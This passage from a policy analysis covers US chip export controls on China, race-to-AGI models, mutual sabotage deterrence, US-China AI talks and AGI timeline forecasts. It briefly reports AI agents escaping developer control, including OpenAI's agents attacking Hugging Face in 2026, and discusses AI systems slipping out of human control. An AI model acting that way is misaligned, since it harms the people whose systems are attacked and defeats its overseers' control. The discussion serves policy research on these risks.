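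Other obstacles depend less on how good the models are. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, regulation, legal compliance, old computer systems, cultural adjustment and political opposition, and concludes that automating the economy would still take time even if models improved quickly. Better models could deal with old computer systems but would help much less with courts and voters. Governments could remove some legal obstacles, and would have the strongest reason to do so for their armed forces.

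Someone can accept that diffusion is slow and still support controls. Every copy of a model needs chips to run, so a country short of chips cannot use AI widely, however good its models are. Patel made this point to Huang by arguing that a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand. If national power comes from widespread use, as Ding believes, limiting the chips China uses to run its models could matter for decades, provided China cannot make enough of its own.

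### Self-reliance and dependence on American chips

Restrictions may help China build up its own chip industry. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, and Huawei can spend the money on developing better chips. Programmers then write more software for Huawei's chips, which makes them more attractive to other customers.

Nvidia chief Jensen Huang has made this argument for years. On 1 December he repeated it in written remarks to members of the House of Representatives, saying that a ban on all chip sales would lead China to expand its own chip industry (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that the country should get the most advanced chips first, and more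 of them than any other country (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

Huang made this case much more fully on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April. He described AI as an industry with five layers, including energy, chips, models and applications, and said the United States should try to win in all of them. He argued that export controls give up the second-largest market for chips to protect the companies that make models. Huang said that half of the world's AI developers are in China and that China contributes more open models than any other country. If they design their models for Huawei's chips, he argued, customers in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia who adopt the models will have a reason to buy Huawei's chips too.

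Huang also argued that controls couldn't keep China from building dangerous AI, because China has abundant energy and can make up for slower chips by using more of them, and because its researchers can find more efficient algorithms. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly argues that controls on hardware alone will largely fail to slow China, partly because of smuggling and partly because AI progress now depends less on hardware than it used to.

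#### The argument inside the Trump administration

Sacks brought this reasoning into government. In July 2025 the administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip weaker than the H200. Sacks defended the decision as a way to keep Huawei from gaining world market share, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). In September Sacks wrote that it was time for Washington to "update its assumptions" about export controls and let American chip companies sell abroad under security requirements, as quoted in Inside Trade's *White House adviser* (2025).

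By then the White House was measuring the AI race by market share. Sriram Krishnan, who worked under Sacks, argued that American sales reduce Huawei's revenue and so slow its technical progress, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Axios pointed out that the government was weakening this plan by taking a cut of the exporters' sales. If revenue helps Huawei develop better chips, it also helps Nvidia, and the cut leaves Nvidia with less of it.

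This argument leads to a sliding scale for chip controls, as Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* explains. The Biden administration set a fixed limit on the performance of chips sold to China. Once Huawei can make a chip that meets the limit, it has the Chinese market for anything better to itself. Under a sliding scale, the United States would permit sales of better chips as Huawei's chips improved. American companies could keep competing, but the controls would deny China less and less in absolute terms.

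#### Nvidia's interest

Nvidia would make a lot of money from this policy. ABC News reported that on a 2025 earnings call, Huang valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion and complained that American companies were all but shut out of it. At the Senate hearing in December, Elizabeth Warren accused him of spending years increasing Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). During Huang's 11-day absence, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, although it had permission to sell them.

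People who don't share Nvidia's commercial interest make the same argument. Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, contends in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the United States is building up the rival it fears by pushing Chinese companies toward local suppliers. He adds that the AI developers calling for tighter controls want protection from competition. Both sides therefore have commercial motives, and the argument still needs an answer regardless of who makes it.

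#### Would sales keep China dependent?

Patel's main reply to Huang was that earlier American sales had not kept China dependent. Apple sold iPhones there and Tesla sold electric cars, but Chinese companies came to dominate both markets. Huang answered that chips are different because programmers build up software for one family of chips and then find it hard to switch, which is why Intel-style and Arm processors have lasted. Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and Huang replied that changing chips takes a lot of work.

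Both points seem right, but they apply to different customers. A large AI developer can pay engineers to adapt its models to new chips, while a small company will usually buy chips that work immediately. Huang's argument is therefore stronger for small developers and buyers in poorer countries than for China's leading AI companies, which worry US officials most.

Patel also asked how Nvidia's chips could be so much better that Chinese companies would choose them, if China would do just as well without them. Huang said that companies without a better option take the only one they have. But if the chips are better, selling them gives China more effective computing power, and Huang did not dispute that the United States would be further ahead if other countries had none. When Patel asked about this drawback, Huang pointed to another, the loss of the Chinese market. They therefore disagree partly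 about which is worse.

China's behaviour is the best evidence against the policy of selling it American chips to keep it from building its own chip industry. In September 2025 Beijing told its technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reported that in December, days after Trump approved the H200, Sacks said China was "rejecting our chips". Sacks thought it was doing so because it wanted independence in semiconductors, according to a repost of the story by Advisor Perspectives (2025). If Beijing wants its own chip industry whatever Washington does, selling it American chips will not prevent one. Mueller cites the $47 billion state chip fund that China launched in May 2024 as a sign of the same determination.

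Controls can still speed up China's effort to build its own chip industry. Beijing can order companies to buy local chips, but companies that prefer Nvidia's have reason to look for exceptions, and a US ban removes those exceptions. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast China's industry would have grown without the controls.

Supporters of controls doubt that China's chip industry will grow fast enough to matter. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that AI chips differ from other products China has learned to make itself. Smith (2026) concluded in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* that the controls were holding back Chinese AI. Demand for Nvidia's chips has also continued despite the bans. Nanos, Patel and Sherman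 (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

Any leverage the United States gained by supplying China would depend on the possibility of a cutoff, and the more likely a cutoff seems, the more reason Chinese companies have to find other suppliers. American policy has changed several times since 2022, so they have good reason to expect it to change again.

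### Why a later AGI weakens the case for controls

Controls do the most good in their early years, when China has few chips of its own. The harm grows later, as American companies lose more sales and Chinese suppliers improve. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* therefore treats the date of transformative AI as the central question. If it is two or three years away, controls could limit how widely China uses advanced AI when it matters most. If it is a decade or more away, China will probably have learned to make the chips itself, and the United States will have lost the revenue for nothing.

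Suppose controls cost American companies the same amount every year and China needs ten years to make enough good chips. If AGI arrives in year three, American companies have paid for three years and China is still short of chips. If it arrives in year fifteen, the companies have paid for fifteen years, and China has had its own supply for the last five.

Slow diffusion would give China more time to catch up, just as a late AGI would. If AGI arrives in 2028 but takes until 2040 to change economies and armies, China has twelve more years to build a chip industry before the change is complete. Ding concludes that if AI has little effect on national power for a decade or more, the benefits of controls shrink and their drawbacks matter more. One drawback is that companies rearrange their supply chains so that future American controls cannot reach them.

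The International Center for Law & Economics warns of another danger that grows in the same way, a Chinese attack on Taiwan. China's reliance on Taiwanese chips gives it a reason not to attack the island. If controls reduce that reliance, Chinese leaders might decide that a war would hurt the United States more than China.

Some costs have not grown as critics expected. American makers of chipmaking equipment warned of a "death spiral" when the controls began, but the center cites industry research that found their business did very well in the first two years. Nvidia loses Chinese customers but may gain if the controls slow its Chinese competitors.

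A late AGI also weakens the case for controls only if China can replace what the United States withholds. If McGuire is right that Huawei cannot catch up, controls could still be limiting Chinese AI in year fifteen. A long wait would then increase the downsides of controls without making them useless, and slow-acting controls on chipmaking equipment would become more valuable. Assessing the controls therefore requires estimating both when AGI will arrive and when China will be able to supply itself.

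## The case that near AGI calls for agreement between rivals

Some people who expect AGI soon want the United States and China to agree on limits, with each able to verify that the other is complying, rather than have the United States try to win a race. They think a country that builds superintelligence in a hurry may well lose control of it, which would be a disaster for everyone, whichever country got there first.

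### The argument

Supporters of an agreement share Anthropic's expectation that AI will soon take over AI research and that progress will then speed up. They add that nobody knows how to control systems much more capable than people. Learning how will take time, and a developer is unlikely to slow down for it when a rival is close behind. On this view, restrictions meant to secure American dominance increase the danger, because they give China more reason to race.

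*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the philosophical case for agreement. It argues that racing sacrifices safety for speed, may bring smaller rewards than it seems to, and makes opponents more likely to race. People who favor racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States does better by racing whatever China does. But the dilemma treats China's choice as independent of America's, so it is a poor guide if American racing makes China more likely to race.

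Supporters differ on what should replace the race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while people kept using today's safe applications. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The AI Futures Project would let development continue slowly under joint supervision. Others expect rivals to restrain each other by threatening sabotage.

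### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI. It works as follows:

- Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down.
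- The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

The number e measures enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. That is enough to beat any rival that keeps all its precautions if µ is 1, but often not enough if µ is 10.

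If two teams, with e and µ both equal to 1, don't know how capable either of them is, each wins half the time. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x. Winning instead of losing is worth s to it, so its expected payoff rises by sx. But its AI also becomes more likely to fail in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by x/2. The gain and loss are equal when s is 1/2, so both teams choose that level, and the probability of disaster is 50%.

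The formulas for this and other cases give the following probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In these examples, the risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, and falls when skill matters more. It is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

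#### What a large lead does

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, d, over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − d, for an expected payoff of roughly s − d. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The second team therefore stops competing once s is no higher than d/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being challenged. If e is 1, a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% risk of disaster, while a lead of 1 removes the risk.

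This supports Anthropic's claim that a large lead makes AI safer. But chip controls could increase enmity as well as the lead, and the trailing team's enmity matters here because that team decides whether to gamble. Nobody has measured how much controls change the lead or the enmity. Suppose they raise the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3. If they also raise China's enmity from 0.5 to 0.6, the risk falls from 60% to 50%. If they raise it to 1 instead, the risk grows to 70%.

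The lead in the formula is the gap between the top two teams. The top two AI companies are both American, so holding China back does not widen the gap between them. A national lead allows more caution only if American companies agree to slow down together, as Amodei has proposed.

#### Models in which rivals can respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. When this risk is low, both race. When it is high, they hold back even without a treaty, with the leader pausing until safety research or its rival catches up. In between, either outcome is possible. Fudenberg and Koh think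 their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, an agreement would help most in the middle range, where each side might hold back if it expected the other to.

Secrecy is dangerous in this model because it makes restraint harder to sustain. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, one that breaks its word can build a larger lead before the other responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that risk is lowest when teams know nothing, but their teams could not react to one another's moves. Governments can react, so the newer result is the better guide to whether inspections would help.

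*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race if the winner gains a large advantage, however bad the shared catastrophe would be. Fear of disaster may therefore not be enough to stop a race between states that also fear coming second.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A state that expects to lose the race can also attack the leader's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (March 2025) made this the basis of a strategy they called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most advanced AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

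If Chinese leaders learned that an American company was about to hand all its research over to AI, they might prefer to stop the project while they still could. If the project succeeded, the United States might soon have weapons that China could not match, perhaps including defenses that would make China's nuclear missiles useless. China could not rely on an American promise to use them peacefully. If the company lost control of its AI, China would suffer too. The United States would face the same choice if China were ahead.

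Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such attacks are feasible because the largest data centers are too big and hot to bury easily, most AI companies have weak security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and escalate to missile strikes. To make the situation more stable, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to tell each other which projects they would attack, above all fully autonomous AI research, and eventually to let each other inspect data centers. MAIM threatens to stop a project before it is complete, rather than to retaliate after an attack as nuclear deterrence does.

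Hendrycks and colleagues support chip controls, but mainly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. If they are right about sabotage, controls that give the United States an overwhelming lead over China could provoke it. The model by Armstrong and colleagues omits this danger because its teams cannot attack one another, so a large lead may be less safe in practice than it appears in the model.

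#### Objections to the idea

States may not be able to see what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centers but may miss a better algorithm, as American officials did before DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025. Spies would also have to watch many companies at once, and a breakthrough could come too quickly to notice. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. It could also miss a real bid and respond too late. Each side might also strike early because it expected the other to.

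Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, and that warnings and inspections would reduce them. This is a fair defense of inspections, but a weaker defense of the proposed limit on fully autonomous research. Companies are automating their work gradually, so a breach of that limit would be hard to detect from outside.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organization RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat to destroy a rival's AI program would deter anyone. They argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its program as by having it destroyed, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which would slow it down. That makes the threat useful for delaying a determined state, but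 it does not show that the state would stop.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage when their models are only months apart. They also think that sabotage is less reliable than nuclear retaliation and that its victims could not always tell who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, and that automated research could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one.

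AI progress could be too fast for the plan to work, even if everyone accepted its logic. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* emphasizes that outsiders must be able to detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put this at months to years.

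Two of the RAND commentators, Michael Mazarr and Karl Mueller, have also proposed ways to make states less afraid of coming second. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry hard to disrupt, much as the superpowers made their nuclear rivalry more stable during the Cold War. A country that could survive a rival's head start would have less reason to race and less to fear from supplying that rival with chips.

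### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a US-China agreement is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. The group described the scenario in its announcement as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030, until 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes an agreement that would not require the two governments to trust each other. They would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move them all to data centers that both could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly training AI on the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. AI companies would keep developing and selling models, but only up to a limit that both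 governments would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they would pause development at the level of the most capable humans and use AI systems at that level to work out how to control superintelligence.

China would have two reasons to accept the plan. It shares the fear of losing control of AI, and it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The plan therefore depends partly on an American lead, which chip controls help maintain. The plan would also keep strict chip controls, but China would help enforce them and they would apply to American chips too. Scher and colleagues accept an even larger sacrifice, acknowledging that the United States would give up its lead under their proposal.

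Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, would start by regulating AI at home and then invite China to match the rules, according to a summary of a July interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He expects slower American progress to slow China as well. This is plausible to the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models, but would not hold for methods they invent themselves.

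Critics doubt that either country could carry out the plan. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, writes that an American president could not simply reorganize a privately owned industry, because Congress and the courts would also have a say. Friedman adds that AI could further concentrate power in China's ruling party. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan half a deal, since it explains how governments would monitor chips but not how they would make decisions together. The governments would have to agree on when to raise the limit, for example, and the more cautious one could hold up the other.

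If AGI is near, an agreement is more urgent but also harder to finish in time. The equipment for monitoring data centers would take one to two years to develop, and negotiations would probably add to that. If AGI arrives in 2028, the governments would have to begin almost immediately. Arms control agreements also tend to break down, as Astral Codex Ten notes. The last US-Russian treaty limiting nuclear weapons expired in 2026.

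### The case for negotiating from a lead

Supporters of tighter controls think a large lead is the best route to restraint, because a country far ahead can pause without being overtaken and a country far behind has more to gain from a deal. The racing model supports the first claim if enmity does not rise too much, and Plan A relies on the second. But the leader must be willing to give up some of its advantage, and its companies and voters may see less reason to do so as the lead grows.

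Supporters also argue that American developers are more careful. Their main evidence is the test that Anthropic cites, which the Commerce Department's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran in 2025 on models that are now older. A DeepSeek model complied with nearly all malicious requests, while American models complied with few. The difference is large enough to matter for crime and terrorism. However, DeepSeek publishes its weights, which lets users remove the safeguards, so better refusals would have given only limited protection.

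Refusing harmful requests is also different from staying under human control. American companies have had serious failures of control, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in 2026. Anthropic points out that few Chinese AI companies publish safety evaluations, but this is weaker evidence about what they do in private. These findings give some reason to prefer American developers, but not to trust any developer to build superintelligence safely in a race.

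### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). AI topped the agenda for the September meeting because of worries about catastrophic risks, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

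The September state visit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical, though the American one says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The leaders also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

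A hotline could prevent some of the mistakes that worry critics of MAIM. If an American company lost control of AI agents that then attacked Chinese computers, Washington could warn Beijing that the attack was an accident. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe it, since the channel includes no inspections. The hotline was also slow to appear, and on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He said the dialogue would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before release.

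Six days later the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on remote access to chips. They took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had nevertheless agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that competition would not affect this agreement, and that a continued American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

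The meeting did not settle the dispute over chips. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported no new agreement on advanced technology. Trump held what Bessent called a "very firm line". The H200 remained the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, and Chinese companies were ordering few H200s. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new chip restrictions would test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

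The United States tightened its chip controls in the autumn and China still agreed to the statement on military AI, which suggests that the controls don't rule out cooperation on AI. But neither government has accepted inspections or limits on training, which would require real sacrifices. China might refuse those while the United States withholds its best chips. The American lead hasn't made Washington eager for restraint either. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

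## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Forecasts made in 2026 date AGI's arrival from 2027 to the late 2050s. Leaders of AI companies mostly expect it before 2030, as do some forecasters who extrapolate from recent progress. Panels of experts give much later dates. Different definitions explain part of the gap, but some forecasters disagree by decades about nearly the same milestone.

### Leaders of AI companies

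Kanchwala reported in October 2026 that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, which means between late 2028 and late 2029. In November, Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 above 50%, and provisionally at 65%. The two forecasts are compatible because Minimal AGI is a lower bar and could arrive a year or two earlier. Legg has kept to roughly the same date since at least the end of 2011, when he wrote in a blog post that he expected human-level AI around 2028.

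Amodei's forecast has moved since January 2025, when he gave 2026 or 2027 as the most likely date in an essay. Anthropic made a similar prediction about "powerful AI", which Amodei had defined in an earlier essay as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an article from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but argues that it should have been more precise and included intermediate steps that others could check. The article also explains why the prediction is unlikely to come true. By May 2026 Anthropic was writing about 2028 instead.

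In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that it might fail. A system could meet the second target without being able to do a lawyer's job, although OpenAI might then use it to build one that could. September 2026 has passed, but "intern" is too vague a standard to tell whether OpenAI met the first target.

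### Panels and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The experts and superforecasters who took part included 264 who had also answered the panel's first survey in 2025.

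To meet the institute's 90th-percentile standard, a system must also be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human workers, and outperform professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. The survey asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. It then asked when they would agree, assuming they did.

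The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree this century that AGI exists. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On that rough calculation, AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement this century, with a median date of 2047.

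Small changes in a question can move the answer by decades. The research group AI Impacts polled 2,778 AI researchers for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and they gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the survey asked about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The two dates should be close together, since occupations consist of tasks. The survey a year earlier had given 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. Because the answers vary this much, they are weak evidence for any particular year.

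Anthropic asked about a narrower milestone in *The AI expectations gap*, a survey it conducted in August and published in October 2026. Among Anthropic staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about how fast it would improve. A Nobel-level discovery requires much less than AGI, since a system could make one in chemistry and still be poor at most jobs.

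On 4 September 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, was that AGI would arrive in February 2033, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. The reader did not say which Metaculus question the date came from. The site's main AGI question requires, among other things, that the system can assemble a model car from instructions, so if the date comes from that question, it is for a system that can do physical as well as cognitive work.

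### Extrapolating from past progress

#### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert takes. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may take ten minutes.

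Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method. METR collects the times that people need for a set of mostly software tasks, then runs each model about eight times on each task. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. In one common form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance is one half.

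Higher reliability makes the horizon much shorter. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. The following are some of METR's results:

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | early 2025 | about 50 minutes | – |
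| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | 3 hours 6 minutes |

The figures for GPT-2 and Opus 4.6 come from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), and the Claude 3.7 Sonnet figure comes from METR's original paper (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others, 2025). METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, so the earlier and later figures are only roughly comparable.

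The original paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3 times a year. Growth since 2024 has been faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on GreaterWrong, put it at 10 times a year after the January revision, or one doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep increasing the share of compute used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as rapidly as they had been.

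Time horizon estimates are least certain for long tasks, which matter most for AGI. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimates for the rest. The trend also changes somewhat with the mix of tasks.

Doubling the length of a task does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. A model's time horizon could therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes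 growth through the easier range may be too steep to extrapolate. This is less of a problem for estimates that use only recent models, whose horizons are already well beyond 30 minutes.

#### Turning a trend into a date

To get a date from the time horizon, a forecaster chooses a target and assumes a doubling time:

- doublings needed = log₂(target ÷ current horizon)
- months to wait = doublings needed × doubling time

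Suppose the target is an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026. Getting from there to 2,000 hours takes log₂(2,000 ÷ 3.1), or about 9.3 doublings. If each takes four months, models reach the target 37 months later, in May 2029. Other targets and doubling times give these dates:

| Target (80% horizon) | Doublings | Every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
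|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | September 2027 | March 2028 | August 2029 |
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | August 2028 | May 2029 | September 2031 |
| 3 working years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | December 2028 | November 2029 | August 2032 |

All nine dates start from the same measurement, yet they span five years. Tripling the target from one year to three adds only about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the middle speed. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven adds more than two years, because the change applies to every doubling.

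None of these is a date for AGI itself. Nobody knows what time horizon on software tasks, if any, would mean that a model could also run a company or teach a class. Forecasting AGI this way therefore also requires an assumption about how well software ability predicts ability at other work.

The institute's panel expected much slower progress. Its median forecasts for when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings above Mythos Preview's result, so a model would reach it in late September 2026 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in January 2027 if it doubles every seven. The experts' date makes sense only if progress slows sharply or METR runs out of tasks long enough to measure it.

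#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It covers more kinds of work than the time horizon and does not depend on human completion times. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record the following week. Epoch had earlier found that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024.

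In August the AI Futures Project used 161 as the current ECI in its model and assumed growth of 15 points a year. At that rate the index would have reached 174 in about June 2027, seven months later than it did. A single release can be well above a trend, so this is weak evidence that progress has permanently sped up.

No score on the index corresponds to AGI, and neither does any time horizon, so forecasters have to relate the index to something else. The AI Futures Project notes that the leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, and has used this to estimate when AI will automate coding. That requires another guess about how much a company would earn once its models could automate coding.

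### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project became known for Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Since then the group has built a mathematical model and has published several revisions of its forecasts, which use three main milestones:

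- Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the group's definition of AGI.

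#### How the model works

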